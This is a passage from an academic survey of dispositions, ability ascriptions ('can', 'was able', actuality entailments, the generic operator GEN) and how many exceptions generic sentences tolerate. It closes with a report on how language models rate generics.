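He connects dispositions with conditionals through "activation". When something activates x's disposition to M when C, either x Ms immediately or a process begins such that x would M if the process continued uninterrupted. If a poison is already damaging someone's organs when the antidote arrives, such a process has begun and the antidote interrupts it. Bubble wrap round a dropped vase stops the process from starting, so the vase's disposition stays dormant. The chip's disposition also stays dormant, because its fan and heatsink are always working. His account doesn't require the chip ever to overheat or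 the habitual about it to be true, which is an advantage over Fara's account.

Kroll admits that "without interruption" is itself an escape clause. He defends it by arguing that a directed process has its own outcome, so an interruption is whatever keeps the process from reaching that outcome. This is reasonable if we already know that the process is directed at breaking. But when a vase survives a blow, Kroll can say either that something interrupted the process or that the blow never activated the disposition, and he gives no test for activation that is independent of our judgement about the case. He concedes that his own intuitions about some finks are unclear. Kroll leaves "activated" and "directed" unexplained, as Fara does "permissible", but he at least offers an explanation of why a disposition should support a conditional at all.

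### What the objection leaves standing

In his dissertation, Fara sought the truth conditions of sentences of the form "x is disposed to M when C". An account can get those right without reducing dispositions to anything simpler. Kroll notes, following David Manley, that even if the simple conditional analysis were correct, it would not tell us what dispositions are. People could accept it and still disagree about whether a disposition is a further property that makes the conditional true or just the fact that the conditional is true. The circularity that Martin and Yli-Vakkuri point to therefore defeats only a reductive account. Mary's case is a more serious problem for Fara because it concerns whether his truth conditions are correct.

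Yli-Vakkuri's proof also deals only with habituals that have a when-clause. Fara points out, in a passage that van Rooij and Schulz quote, that he may be disposed to stutter and his drainpipe disposed to leak, with no condition mentioned. "If C were the case, the drainpipe would leak" can't be the right analysis, because there is nothing to put in place of C. "The drainpipe leaks" is a habitual, so the habitual account covers these dispositions, which a conditional account doesn't. We still have to decide which exceptions are permissible, for example which dry days count against the claim that the drainpipe leaks.

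This doesn't help with abilities, because Fara's definition of ability always includes trying as a condition. Applying Yli-Vakkuri's steps to it turns "S can A" into "S has an intrinsic property in virtue of which, other things being equal, S would A if S tried". This is the old conditional analysis of ability with "other things being equal" and an intrinsic property added. Under this definition, Austin's golfer, who misses a short putt, still has the ability only if the miss is a permissible exception, meaning that something was not equal. But Austin meant that he could have holed it in conditions exactly as they were.

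## Is "can" itself a generic expression?

Fara analysed dispositions in terms of habituals and treated an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries. Linguists came to a similar idea from grammar. They noticed that the meaning of a sentence about ability changes with the tense of its verb, and some concluded that ability ascriptions contain a silent generic operator, GEN, which means roughly "in general". They posit the same operator in habituals such as "Peter sings in the shower". If they are right, "Anna can swim" tolerates exceptions for the same reason that "Anna swims on Mondays" does, and we don't need a theory of dispositions to explain why.

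### A lucky marksman

The linguist Prerna Nadathur quotes a story from the philosopher Irving Thalberg (1972) in *Causal dependence in ability and actuality* (2019). Brown hits three bull's-eyes in a row at a shooting gallery. He had fired 600 rounds before that without coming close, and his later shots are just as wild. Thalberg holds that we may still say Brown was able to hit three bull's-eyes in a row, but that he doesn't have the ability, because he did it "without any regularity". Thalberg concludes that "was able" sometimes means "had the ability" and sometimes means "did".

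The present tense separates the two senses. After the lucky run, it would be odd to say "Brown is able to hit three bull's-eyes in a row", since we wouldn't expect him to do it again. Nadathur (2020), in *Causality and aspect in ability, actuality, and implicativity*, gives a pair of past-tense sentences with the same difference. "In her twenties, Marja was able to swim across Lake Harriet" means that Marja had a certain skill, and it can be true even if she never crossed that lake, for example if she regularly crossed a larger one. "Yesterday morning, Marja was able to swim across Lake Harriet" implies that she crossed it. One crossing is enough to make it true, and we learn little from it about how well she usually swims.

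### "Pouvait" and "a pu"

English uses the same words for both senses, but French often distinguishes them by verb form. The French imperfect describes a past state, a habit or something under way, and the *passé composé* usually presents an event as complete. Linguists call the first kind of form imperfective and the second perfective.

The French verb *pouvoir* means "can". In the imperfect, "Marja pouvait traverser le lac à la nage" means that Marja could swim across the lake, and a speaker may add that she didn't cross it. In the *passé composé*, "Marja a pu traverser le lac à la nage" also translates word for word as "Marja could swim across the lake", but adding that she didn't cross it produces a contradiction. The linguist Rajesh Bhatt described the same contrast in Hindi in 1999. With one ending on the verb for "can", a speaker can say that Yusuf could fly planes but never flew one.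 With another ending, "Yusuf could fly the plane, but he didn't" makes no sense. Linguists call this inference from "could" to "did" the actuality entailment.

The contrast bears on Austin's golfer. In *I Believe I Can φ*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan discuss Jones, a skilled golfer who misses an easy shot. They think that "Jones was able to make that shot" has a true reading and a false one, and that in languages with both imperfective and perfective forms, the imperfective brings out the true reading and the perfective the false one. So Austin and a critic who says that the golfer wasn't able to hole the putt may both be right, about different readings.

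The actuality entailment is puzzling because the usual theory treats "can" as a word for possibility. On this theory, "Marja can swim across the lake" is true if she swims across it in at least one possible world that preserves the relevant circumstances, such as the size of the lake and her strength. If we put that possibility into a completed past, we would expect to learn only that it existed for a while and then ended. Other French expressions behave this way. "Jean a eu la capacité de soulever un frigo" means that Jean had the capacity to lift a fridge, and a speaker can add that he didn't lift one. The sentence suggests only that he has since lost the capacity. *Pouvoir* itself has no actuality entailment when it means "may". Someone who says "Jean a pu partir", meaning that Jean may have left, can add that he may have stayed.

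### Bhatt's proposal

Bhatt began with the sense in which "was able" means "did". He proposed that "able", like its French and Hindi counterparts, means roughly "manage" and does not express possibility. Linguists call "manage" an implicative verb because "Marja managed to swim across the lake" entails that she swam across it. If "a pu" means "managed to", the actuality entailment needs no further explanation. Both "Timmy managed to breathe normally" and "Timmy was able to breathe normally" also suggest that breathing was difficult for him, and both sound odd if he is healthy.

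Bhatt then had to explain how the same word can ascribe an ability that nobody has used. His answer was that the imperfective form brings GEN with it. Nadathur (2022), in *Causation and the logic of ability*, sets out the rule like this:

GEN(P) is true in a world w if and only if P is true in every world in norm(w).

Here norm(w) is the set of worlds that count as normal by the standards of w. "Olga pouvait soulever un frigo" ("Olga could lift a fridge") therefore means that in every normal world, an event of Olga managing to lift a fridge is going on at the past time under discussion.

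The rule doesn't require Olga ever to have lifted a fridge, because the actual world need not be one of the normal ones. She may never have come across a fridge that needed lifting. Mari and Martin, in *Tense, Abilities and Actuality Entailment*, attribute this to the standard view that GEN needs no instance to verify it, which is also why Mary can handle the mail from Antarctica when none has ever arrived. The rule allows exceptions for the same reason. If Olga drops the fridge because the floor is wet, the occasion wasn't normal and doesn't count. Normality has the same role here as permissibility has in Fara's rule.

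The proposal explains both judgments about the marksman. Brown managed to hit three bull's-eyes that afternoon, so "Brown was able to hit three bull's-eyes" is true in one sense. The generic claim that he has the ability is false, because in normal worlds his shots miss.

Taken literally, the rule is too demanding, because it requires Olga to be lifting a fridge at the relevant time in every normal world. Many people strong enough to lift a fridge would normally be doing something else. GEN therefore has to range over a narrower set of cases, such as normal occasions on which Olga tries to lift a fridge, and the rule doesn't specify how to choose that set.

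### Why "able" cannot simply mean "manage"

The French verbs *pouvoir* ("be able to") and *réussir* ("manage") behave differently in the imperfect, which is a problem for the view that "able" means "manage", since the two should then behave alike in every tense. A speaker who says "Jean réussissait à s'enfuir" ("Jean managed to escape") cannot add that he never escaped. With *pouvoir*, the imperfect removes this entailment. According to Mari and Martin, Bhatt himself noticed the problem, and Valentine Hacquard later raised it as an objection to his view.

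A defender might say that GEN needs an actual instance only in some sentences, such as the habituals about Mary and her confiscated cigarettes, which seemed to need one. But the defender would then have to explain why GEN needs an instance with "manage" and not with "able", when the two words supposedly mean the same thing.

This damages Bhatt's account of unexercised abilities, which depends entirely on GEN cancelling the entailment. Nadathur's example is Marja, who was able to swim across Lake Nokomis in her twenties but always did her laps in Lake Harriet. The sentence is true although she has no record of crossing Lake Nokomis. If GEN doesn't generally weaken "managed", Bhatt hasn't explained why the sentence is true. Nadathur infers that the reliability we expect of an ability is different from past regularity.

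Hacquard's second objection is that Bhatt makes *pouvoir* ambiguous. The same French verb expresses ability, permission and what may be the case, and many unrelated languages also use one word for all three. That would be a strange coincidence if the ability sense were a separate word meaning "manage".

Hacquard's own account, from 2006, keeps "can" as a word for possibility and explains the entailment by the order in which the parts of the sentence combine. On this account, "Olga a pu soulever un frigo" means that an event took place in the actual world, and that in some world compatible with the circumstances this event is one in which Olga lifts a fridge. To conclude that she actually lifted one, Hacquard assumes that an event keeps its description from world to world, so a fridge-lifting in one world is a fridge-lifting in every world where it occurs. For the imperfect, Hacquard relies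 on GEN, as Bhatt does.

Nadathur raises two difficulties. First, *réussir* should again lose its entailment in the imperfect, but it doesn't. Second, under Hacquard's assumption, "Jane a pu prendre le train" (she was able to take the train) and "Jane a dû prendre le train" (she had to take it) both amount to saying that Jane took the train, so they should be interchangeable. But if Jane could have travelled another way, only the first sentence is acceptable.

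On Hacquard's view, the bare meaning of "able" is weak, and the word seems strong in ordinary use because GEN is usually present. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, test this with Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard. "Yesterday at 3 p.m., Susie was able to hit a bullseye" doesn't seem clearly true, even when we read it as ascribing an ability rather than reporting a hit. GEN doesn't combine easily with phrases that fix an exact time, so it can't be what makes the sentence hard to accept. Some of the strength of "able" must therefore come from the word itself.

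### Explanations that use less of GEN

Nadathur keeps part of Bhatt's comparison. On her account, "manage" and "able" both presuppose that some action would cause the result and that the result would not occur without it. "Marja managed to cross the lake" says that she performed the action, whereas "Marja was able to cross the lake" says only that it was available to her. The perfective form usually presents events, so it turns the available action into a performed one. The same happens with adjectives. The French perfective "Juno a été rapide", literally "Juno was fast", means that Juno did something quickly.

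This also deals with the marksman case. We can see in hindsight that something Brown did produced the three hits, so the right action was available to him then. We have no evidence that it will be available next time, so we don't say that he is able to do it again.

Mari and Martin divide abilities into two kinds. A generic ability is one that the agent could exercise repeatedly, and it can exist without being used. An action-dependent ability, like Brown's, exists only in the performance. Perfective forms describe things with an end, and usually only the performance supplies one, which explains why "a pu" normally implies "did". Their account predicts that this entailment should disappear if the ability itself ended, and they give a French sentence as an example. An engineer says that a new robot "could" (perfective) even iron shirts at a particular stage of its development, but that the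 company removed the function, which nobody had ever tested. The sentence is not contradictory, although the robot never ironed a shirt.

Boylan and Schultheis, in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, derive the actuality entailment without GEN or two kinds of ability. They observe that both "Luc n'a pas pu soulever la valise" (Luc was not able to lift the suitcase) and the question whether he was able to lift it suggest that Luc tried, so the perfective sentence presupposes an attempt. If "Luc was able to lift it" also means "if Luc tried, he lifted it", as the old conditional analysis holds, it follows by modus ponens that he lifted it.

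Fara objected to conditional analyses for allowing this step, but it seems correct for the perfective. "A pu" implies success, so the claim is false if the attempt failed, even because of a wet floor or bad luck. Only the other reading, which French puts in the imperfect and English usually puts in the present, allows exceptions.

### GEN applied to being able on an occasion

Bhatt's proposal applies GEN to doing something. Another possibility is to apply it to being able to do something on a particular occasion. Mandelkern and colleagues start from an account of specific ability, which improves on the conditional analysis by asking about any action the person might try:

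S can A on a given occasion if and only if there is some practically available action B such that, if S tried to do B, S would A.

An action is practically available, roughly, if the person could reasonably choose it in order to do A, which normally requires knowing that it is a way of doing A. The account explains why Susie's announcement that she can hit the bullseye with this throw doesn't seem true. There is no action of which we can say that she would hit the bullseye if she tried it. To get general ability, Mandelkern and colleagues add GEN:

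S can A, in general, if and only if, in a suitable proportion of normal situations, S has some practically available action B such that S would A if S tried to do B.

Their example is the basketball player Stephen Curry facing a difficult three-point shot. "Curry can make this shot" seems true in many contexts, although he may well miss. On the generic reading, it means that he can make this kind of shot, and the proportion he must make for it to be true depends on context. When most players nearly always miss such a shot, making half, or even fewer, may be enough. Kendrick (2025), in *Ability Modals and Homogeneity*, gives Curry's success rate from beyond the three-point line as 42.6%.

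Since GEN is a separate element, it can take more than one position in the sentence, and Mandelkern and colleagues use this to explain an old ambiguity. "John can speak Greek" usually means that John is fluent. That is, in general, there is something he can do to speak Greek. But the sentence can also mean that John, who has never learned any Greek, could learn it, unlike an ape. In that case, there is something he can do now, such as taking lessons, that would make it true that, in general, he speaks Greek.

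GEN also lets them account for masks. Suppose you could normally break the vase on your desk by dropping it, but somebody has wrapped it in bubble wrap that you can't remove. Mandelkern and colleagues say you can't break it right now but can in general, because in normal situations the vase isn't wrapped. On Fara's account, you would have the ability, but the bubble wrap would mask it. The two descriptions differ less than they seem, since both allow you to keep the general ability despite a failure with an identifiable cause.

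"Curry can make this shot right now" is a harder case because "right now" rules out GEN. If Curry took the shot and missed because he was too tired to escape his defender, Mandelkern and colleagues say he wasn't able to make it. If he missed because he didn't know a teammate was about to block the defender, there is a sense in which he was able to make it, because he would have scored if he had known and used this. If he missed because he lost concentration, they are inclined to say he was able to make it. They suggest that he tried only to make the shot, and never tried the precise action that would have worked, such as aiming with a certain arc and spin.

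That last answer seems strained. Suppose Curry concentrates, aims with exactly the arc and spin he intends, and the ball bounces out because his wrist moved a millimetre too far. One can insist that he didn't succeed in trying the right action, but then trying the right action becomes nearly as hard as scoring. Alternatively, one can say that he was unable to make that shot and has only the general ability. Defenders of the conditional analysis gave this reply about Austin's golfer, and Austin would have rejected it.

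### Luck and dependence

A success rate alone doesn't distinguish an ability from luck. In one of Nadathur's examples, Karl is about to take a card from a shuffled, face-down deck that is half red and half black. He is able to pick a card that is red or black, but it sounds wrong to say that he is able to pick a red one, even though he would draw red half the time, which is more often than Curry scores from three-point range. Mandelkern and colleagues can explain the difference by the fact that Curry knows which movements tend to score, while Karl doesn't know which card is red.

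Santorio, in *Ability as Dependence Modality*, explains it without appealing to knowledge or action. Santorio agrees that the occasion-specific reading of "able" is basic and that the generic reading comes from adding GEN, but also requires, for the basic reading, that whether S does A depend on features of S, together with the laws of nature and some background facts. Suppose Ava has never thrown a dart. "Ava can hit the target on this throw, since beginners are sometimes lucky" is acceptable, but "Ava is able to hit the target on this throw" isn't. Even certain success isn't enough. Suppose Ben is a mediocre player, and a magician will steer his dart to the target as soon as he releases it. Ben cannot miss, but in a natural sense he isn't able to hit the target, because nothing about him affects the result.

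Santorio's condition applies to things that can't try to do anything. "This algorithm is able to approximate the solutions of these differential equations" and "this theory is able to explain the data" are both ordinary sentences. Mandelkern and colleagues supply an agent for such sentences, so that "This elevator is able to carry three thousand pounds" means that normal people can, in normal situations, make it carry that much. Santorio's explanation is simpler, since it needs only the elevator and a fact about what depends on it. But dependence on S doesn't make success frequent, since most of Curry's misses also depend on Curry. So this account still needs GEN to determine how many misses a general ability allows.

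### Maier's options

The philosopher John Maier (2018), in *Ability, modality, and genericity*, combines the two traditions. He credits the generic account with solving some old problems for theories of ability based on possible worlds, and argues that it has problems of its own, so an account of ability needs both elements. His version begins with options, the actions that are open to an agent at a time. Like Mandelkern and colleagues, he finds two senses of "able":

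S is able to A (general sense) if and only if GEN(S has A as an option).

S is able to A (occasion sense) if and only if S has A as an option.

Tara, a beginner who misses most of her shots, happens to hit a hole in one. It is at least hard to say that she can make a hole in one, although she has just made one. Gina, an excellent golfer who almost always sinks short putts, can sink the short putt in front of her, although she can't guarantee it. If ability were bare possibility, Tara would be able to make a hole in one, and if it required guaranteed success, Gina would be unable to sink the putt. With GEN, Gina is able to sink the putt because sinking a short putt is generally an option for her, and Tara is unable to make a hole in one because that generally isn't an option for her.

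Maier treats options as basic instead of defining them in terms of trying or anything else, and he doesn't require agents to know what their options are. His account therefore avoids the counterexamples to conditionals, but it doesn't settle whether Gina, when she misses, had the option of sinking that putt and failed to take it, or didn't have it. Maier acknowledges two other gaps. He says the solution remains partly "a promissory note" until somebody supplies a satisfactory theory of GEN. His account also doesn't explain the actuality entailment, because people often have the option of doing things that they don't do.

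### The pianist in the cell

In *General ability as generic ability?*, Schwarz (2024) objects to the step that Mandelkern and colleagues, Santorio and Maier all take. A pianist locked in a cell without a piano keeps her general ability to play but lacks the specific ability, which also requires suitable external circumstances.

Suppose we analyse a pianist's specific ability to play as "her internal state and her external circumstances allow her to play". Adding "in general" to this implies that her circumstances generally allow her to play, and so that she generally has a working piano available. That may be false of a good pianist who is serving a long prison sentence or lives in a village without a piano. GEN generalises over both the internal and the external conditions, whereas a general ability depends only on the internal ones.

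Mandelkern and colleagues anticipate this, and reply that what counts as a normal situation depends on the action. When we consider whether George can make great ratatouille, we look only at situations where he has the ingredients and tools. They argue that "George makes great ratatouille", which doesn't contain "can", needs the same restriction.

Schwarz denies that it does. The sentence can be true even if George has vegetables, a pot and a stove on most evenings and hardly ever makes ratatouille. It means that when he makes ratatouille, it is normally great. "George always makes great ratatouille" is likewise restricted to the occasions on which he makes it. This is because the stress is on "great", and the unstressed part of a sentence generally determines which cases count. So the example gives no independent reason to think that GEN can select the cases in which the external conditions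 are satisfied without also requiring the internal ones to be satisfied.

Schwarz adds a comparison with "feasible". "It is feasible for her to play the piano" expresses roughly the specific ability. If a silent GEN could turn specific ability into general ability, the sentence should have a second reading that is true of the pianist in her cell, but it doesn't seem to have one.

The philosopher Simon Kittle distinguishes two senses in which an ability may be general. A person may have it without the opportunity to use it, or it may cover a wide range of circumstances. An ability can be general in only the first sense. For example, a singer may be able to sing in front of one particular aunt, and keep that narrow ability without the opportunity to use it while the aunt is abroad. GEN is well suited to expressing breadth, but the pianist's case is about opportunity.

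A missed putt is a different case, because the golfer has the ball, the green and the club, and still misses. Schwarz's argument therefore leaves open whether GEN explains why someone can fail at an attempt and still have the ability. One could also restrict GEN to the right cases explicitly, by reading "she can play the piano" as "in general, she plays when she tries to and there is a piano". But this is very nearly Fara's definition, which includes a clause about trying in suitable circumstances, and it gives up the idea that GEN alone converts one kind of ability into the other.

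### Exceptions without GEN

Kendrick argues that we don't need GEN even to account for the failed attempts, and compares ability ascriptions with plurals. "The townspeople are asleep" is a claim about all of them, since "although the townspeople are asleep, some of them are awake" is a contradiction. Yet we say it when a few people are still up, as long as they don't matter to the question at hand. Similarly, suppose Bob says he can make a putt, and a sonic boom disturbs his swing. The miss doesn't count against his claim, because the question was whether he can make the putt in normal conditions.

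This works well for the sonic boom but less well for Curry, whose misses mostly come in ordinary play. Kendrick replies with the example of a householder who has left two of eight windows open and says, when rain threatens, "I left the windows open". The sentence is acceptable because two open windows are enough to wet the floor. To apply this to Curry, we would need a question that his successes settle even though he misses more often.

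Kendrick's comparison does explain an asymmetry that GEN doesn't obviously predict. "The townspeople are not asleep" suggests that none of them are. In the same way, a single failure doesn't show that "he can hit the bull's eye" is false, but a single success seems to refute "he can't hit it". Speakers disagree about the cases in between. Many are reluctant to call a player who hits the bull's eye once in ten throws either able or unable to hit it, although one of Kendrick's reviewers found "able" perfectly acceptable.

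The accounts place the tolerance for exceptions in different parts of an ability ascription. For a good golfer who misses one short putt, they compare as follows:

| Account | Where the tolerance sits | When "she can sink short putts" stays true |
|---|---|---|
| Bhatt | In doing: GEN applies to "she manages to sink it" | If she manages it in all normal cases, so that the miss was not a normal one |
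| Mandelkern and colleagues; Santorio | In being able on an occasion: GEN applies to "she is able to sink this one" | If she is, in general, able to sink the putt in front of her |
| Maier | In having an option on an occasion: GEN applies to "sinking it is open to her" | If sinking such putts is, in general, open to her |
| Fara | In a disposition, which a habitual describes: "she sinks it when she tries" | If the miss is a permissible exception |
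| Kendrick | In the choice of cases that matter, without GEN | If the miss has no bearing on the question at issue |

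## How many exceptions can a true generic or habitual sentence have?

Accounts of "can" that use the silent operator GEN don't specify how often somebody has to succeed. Mandelkern and colleagues, for example, leave the proportion to context. Linguists and psychologists have looked for such proportions mostly in generics about kinds. If GEN stood for a fixed percentage, we could find it by checking which generics people accept.

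| Sentence | Share of the kind with the property | Usual judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs bark | about 95% | true |
| Canadians are right-handed | about 80% | false |
| Books are paperbacks | more than half | false |
| Ducks are female | about half | odd or false |
| Ducks lay eggs | less than half | true |
| Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus | about 1% | true |

No minimum percentage can separate the true sentences from the others. Only mature female ducks lay eggs, so fewer ducks lay eggs than are female, and any minimum low enough to admit "ducks lay eggs" also admits "ducks are female". The minimum would have to be as low as about 1% to admit the sentence about mosquitoes, but above 80% to exclude the one about Canadians. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for mosquitoes and Canadians.

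### Majorities and comparisons

The linguist Ariel Cohen proposed in 1999 that a generic works like a sentence with "generally". Tessler and Goodman (2016), in *The Language of Generalization*, describe his two readings. If P(F | K) is the probability that an arbitrary member of kind K has feature F, then:

- "Ks are F" is true on the absolute reading if and only if P(F | K) is more than 0.5.
- "Ks are F" is true on the relative reading if and only if P(F | K) is higher than the probability that an arbitrary member of the alternative kinds has F.

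The relative reading explains the mosquito example, since a mosquito is more likely to carry the virus than an arbitrary animal of another kind. For the ducks, Cohen uses the absolute reading but counts only some of them. Laying eggs belongs to a set of alternative ways of reproducing, such as giving birth to live young, and a duck counts only if it could do one of these things. Drakes can't, so they are excluded, and most of the remaining ducks lay eggs. For "Ducks are female", the alternative is being male, so every duck counts and females are not a majority. Tessler and Goodman object that nobody has explained in any detail how we find the right set of alternatives.

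The sentences that people reject are harder to explain. "Canadians are right-handed" is false on the relative reading, because other people are right-handed just as often. But it is true on the absolute reading, which Cohen treats as the default, so he has to explain why people don't hear it that way. "Books are paperbacks" seems to be true on both readings, since most books are paperbacks and newspapers and magazines hardly ever are. A defender could require the majority to hold in every obvious subdivision of the kind. That would make "Books are paperbacks" false, because most atlases are hardbacks, but "Canadians are right-handed" would still be true, because right-handers are a majority in every province.

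### Normal members

Other theories replace the percentage with a standard of normality, as Bhatt did in his rule for GEN. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* (2025) reports that Jeffry Pelletier and Nicholas Asher interpret "Ks are F" as "all normal Ks are F". A dog that never barks is abnormal, so it doesn't count against "dogs bark". Hardback books and left-handed Canadians are normal, so the theory correctly makes both of those sentences false, however large the majority is.

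Drakes are normal ducks too, so the rule should also make "ducks lay eggs" false. Pelletier and Asher avoid this by applying the rule only to a relevant subset, the mature females. The mosquito example is harder to explain, because a normal mosquito doesn't carry the virus. Ryu, Yang and Park (2022), in *Flexible Acceptance Condition of Generics from a Probabilistic Viewpoint*, make the same objection with "ticks carry Lyme disease".

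*Generalizing About Striking Properties* describes a proposal on which "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" means that something in the biology all mosquitoes share disposes them to carry it, whether or not they do. The 99% of mosquitoes without the virus are then not exceptions, just as a glass that never breaks is no exception to "glass is fragile". But human biology allows people to carry malaria parasites, and "humans carry malaria" is at best odd, so anyone who accepts the proposal has to explain why a shared disposition is enough for mosquitoes but not for humans.

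The philosopher Bernhard Nickel, who defends a normality theory himself, used "elephants live in Africa and Asia" against majority theories. The sentence seems to mean the same as "elephants live in Africa and elephants live in Asia", but a majority of elephants can't live in each place. Replacing "most elephants" with "all normal elephants" doesn't help, since a normal African elephant doesn't live in Asia. A weaker rule, on which "Ks are F" is true if at least one normal way of being a K involves being F, gives the right result for both the elephants and the ducks. But being a paperback is one normal way of being a book, and being female is one normal way of being a duck, so without some further restriction the rule also makes "books are paperbacks" and "ducks are female" true, and people reject those sentences.

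### Characteristic and dangerous properties

According to *MGen* (2025), most linguists take GEN to be a quantifier, an expression of how many, like "usually". Sarah-Jane Leslie denies this. She argues that generics express the mind's default way of generalising, which children use before they master "all" and "most". On her account the number required depends on the property:

- If the property is characteristic of the kind or striking, it is enough that some members have it, provided that the others merely lack it.
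- If the property is neither, almost all members must have it.

A striking property is, roughly, one that people need warning about. Carrying a deadly virus is striking, so "mosquitoes carry the virus" is true even if only 1% of them do. A characteristic property is a kind's version of a feature we expect all similar kinds to have, such as an animal's way of moving or reproducing. Members without the property "merely lack" it if they have no rival property in its place. "Ducks lay eggs" is true because drakes don't reproduce in some other way, but "ducks are female" is false because drakes have a rival property, being male. Being a paperback is neither characteristic nor striking, so "books are paperbacks" isn't true just because most books are.

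Leslie's account handles all these cases, but only if we can recognise characteristic and striking properties without first asking whether the generic sounds true. A partial test for characteristic properties comes from Sandeep Prasada and Elaine Dillingham, who asked whether people would say that a thing has a property by virtue of being the kind of thing it is. It sounds right to say that a dog has four legs by virtue of being a dog, but wrong to say that a barn is red by virtue of being a barn, even though "barns are red" is an acceptable generic.

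The evidence for striking properties is less clear, because dangerous properties are usually also rare. Most animals don't carry the West Nile virus or bite swimmers. Hermans and colleagues point out that people may therefore accept "sharks bite swimmers" because sharks do it more than other animals, not because it is dangerous.

### A threshold that the listener infers

Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman keep the idea of a minimum percentage but don't fix it in advance. They start from a very simple meaning: "Ks are F" is true if the prevalence p, the probability that a member of K has F, is above some threshold θ. The listener knows neither p nor θ, and works out both from the sentence and from background knowledge:

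L(p, θ | u) ∝ [p > θ] × P(θ) × P(p)

L(p, θ | u) is how probable the listener finds the values p and θ after hearing the sentence u. The bracket is 1 if p is above θ and 0 otherwise. P(θ) is the same for every threshold. P(p) is the listener's expectation, before hearing the sentence, about how common the property is in a kind, based on how common it is in other kinds. The sign ∝ means "proportional to".

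For a property that could have any prevalence from 0 to 1, the formula has a simple consequence. The chance that a random threshold lies below p is p itself, so hearing the generic makes the listener multiply the earlier probability of each p by p and rescale. If m is the average prevalence across the kinds the listener has in mind, each probability changes by the factor p/m. A speaker who knows the true prevalence then chooses between uttering the generic and saying nothing, according to which would leave the listener with the better estimate. If λ measures how consistently speakers choose the better option, the probability of endorsing the sentence is:

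(p/m)^λ / ((p/m)^λ + 1)

Tessler and Goodman estimated λ at 2.47 for generics about animals, rounded here to 2.5. Suppose 5% of mosquitoes carry malaria, against an average of 1% for animal kinds. Then p/m is 5 and the probability of endorsement is about 0.98. If 50% of robins lay eggs, against an average of 20%, the probability is 0.91. If 50% of robins are female and so are 50% of every other kind, p/m is 1 and the probability is 0.5, because the listener learns nothing new from the sentence. If 5% of kangaroos have spots, against an average of 10%, it is 0.15. The model uses the average for the alternatives instead of a fixed threshold.

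In their test, about a hundred people agreed or disagreed with thirty generics about animals, and others estimated how common each property was in various kinds. The model accounted for 99.8% of the variance in how often people agreed with the sentences. A version with one fixed threshold, but the same background knowledge and the same choice between saying the sentence and staying silent, accounted for 93%. It predicted as much agreement with "tigers eat people" as with "peacocks have beautiful feathers", but 69% of participants accepted the first and 99% the second. So the comparison with other kinds explains most of the pattern by itself, and the uncertain threshold explains the finer differences. Some participants also said that 100% of robins lay eggs, presumably because they were thinking only of females. The model's input data therefore already partly include the restriction to females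 that Cohen needed.

The thirty sentences were all about animals, and the model fits the other rejected sentences in the table less well. It predicts 0.5 for "Canadians are right-handed", which isn't a clear rejection. If the alternatives to books are newspapers and magazines, m is close to zero and the model predicts that people will accept "books are paperbacks". We could choose other alternatives, but the formula doesn't specify which.

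### Accepting a generic and hearing one

People also seem to accept a generic at a lower prevalence than they infer when they hear one. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*, tested this with invented animals. In one task, people read that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of "lorches" had purple feathers and judged whether "lorches have purple feathers" was true. In the other, people read the generic and estimated what percentage of lorches had purple feathers.

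People who heard the generic took it to be about nearly all lorches, but some accepted the same sentence even at 10% or 30%. For "most lorches have purple feathers" there was hardly any gap: the levels at which people accepted it averaged 76.9%, and people who heard it inferred 78%. Somebody who accepts a sentence at all five levels, including 10%, averages 50%, so the average overstates how common the property must be for some people to accept the sentence. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, note that the gap for generics may help explain how stereotypes spread. A speaker who has seen the property in a few members can sincerely assert the generic, and the hearer will conclude that nearly all members have it.

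Cimpian and colleagues also found that people accept generics about dangerous or distinctive properties more readily. *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments in which danger did raise acceptance, but probably by less than earlier work had claimed. Participants also endorsed some of the linguists' stock examples less than the literature suggests.

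Hermans and colleagues separately varied whether a feature was dangerous, how common it was in a group, and how common it was compared with another group. They showed students tables about two invented groups of aliens and asked whether a generic about one group was a justifiable conclusion, on a scale from −3 to 3. The feature occurred in about 25%, 50% or 75% of that group, and the other group had it equally often or about 20 percentage points more or less often. Among the 175 students analysed, the average ratings for the three levels were −1.31, −0.16 and 1.40. The average changed only from −0.15 to 0.11 depending on whether the other group had the feature more or less often. Danger made a difference only at 50%, where it raised the rating from −0.23 to −0.09.

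The ratings favour something close to Cohen's absolute reading. Prevalence within the group itself explained 66% of the variation in the ratings. The simple difference in prevalence between a kind and its alternatives, which *Generics and Alternatives* proposes as a measure of how assertable a generic is, explained less than 1%. The measure van Rooij and Schulz use in their account of dispositions explained under 7%.

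But the differences between the two groups were modest, and the students judged invented features from a table of numbers. They did not have to decide whether a feature was characteristic of the kind, as we do with "Ducks lay eggs". The phrase "justifiable conclusion" may also have encouraged them to treat the task as a statistics problem, which would help to explain why they found 25% too low when some of Cimpian's participants had accepted 10%.

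### Language models as judges of generics

Language models learn from text, in which generics are common, so researchers have begun to test which theories fit their judgments. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, asked twelve models to rate 84 generics that people had already rated and 732 others from naturally occurring text. They started from a rule that Ryu and colleagues had fitted to human ratings of sentences that ascribe a feature to a kind:

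A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is acceptability from −3 to 3, and P is prevalence from 0 to 100. C is cue validity, also from −3 to 3, which measures how strongly having the property suggests that a thing belongs to the kind. At a prevalence of 5, the rule gives an acceptability of 0.61 if C is 2 and −2.72 if C is −1. At a prevalence of 90, it gives 2.31 and 1.53. So a generic about a rare property is acceptable only if the property is a good clue to the kind, while cue validity matters much less for a common property.

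The two factors affected the models' judgements in the same direction as people's, though less clearly. The models were also more likely to accept sentences about characteristic properties. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed" even though most Canadians are, and nearly all twelve rated right-handedness as uncharacteristic of Canadians. All of them correctly identified which properties were striking, but strikingness had almost no effect on whether they accepted a sentence.

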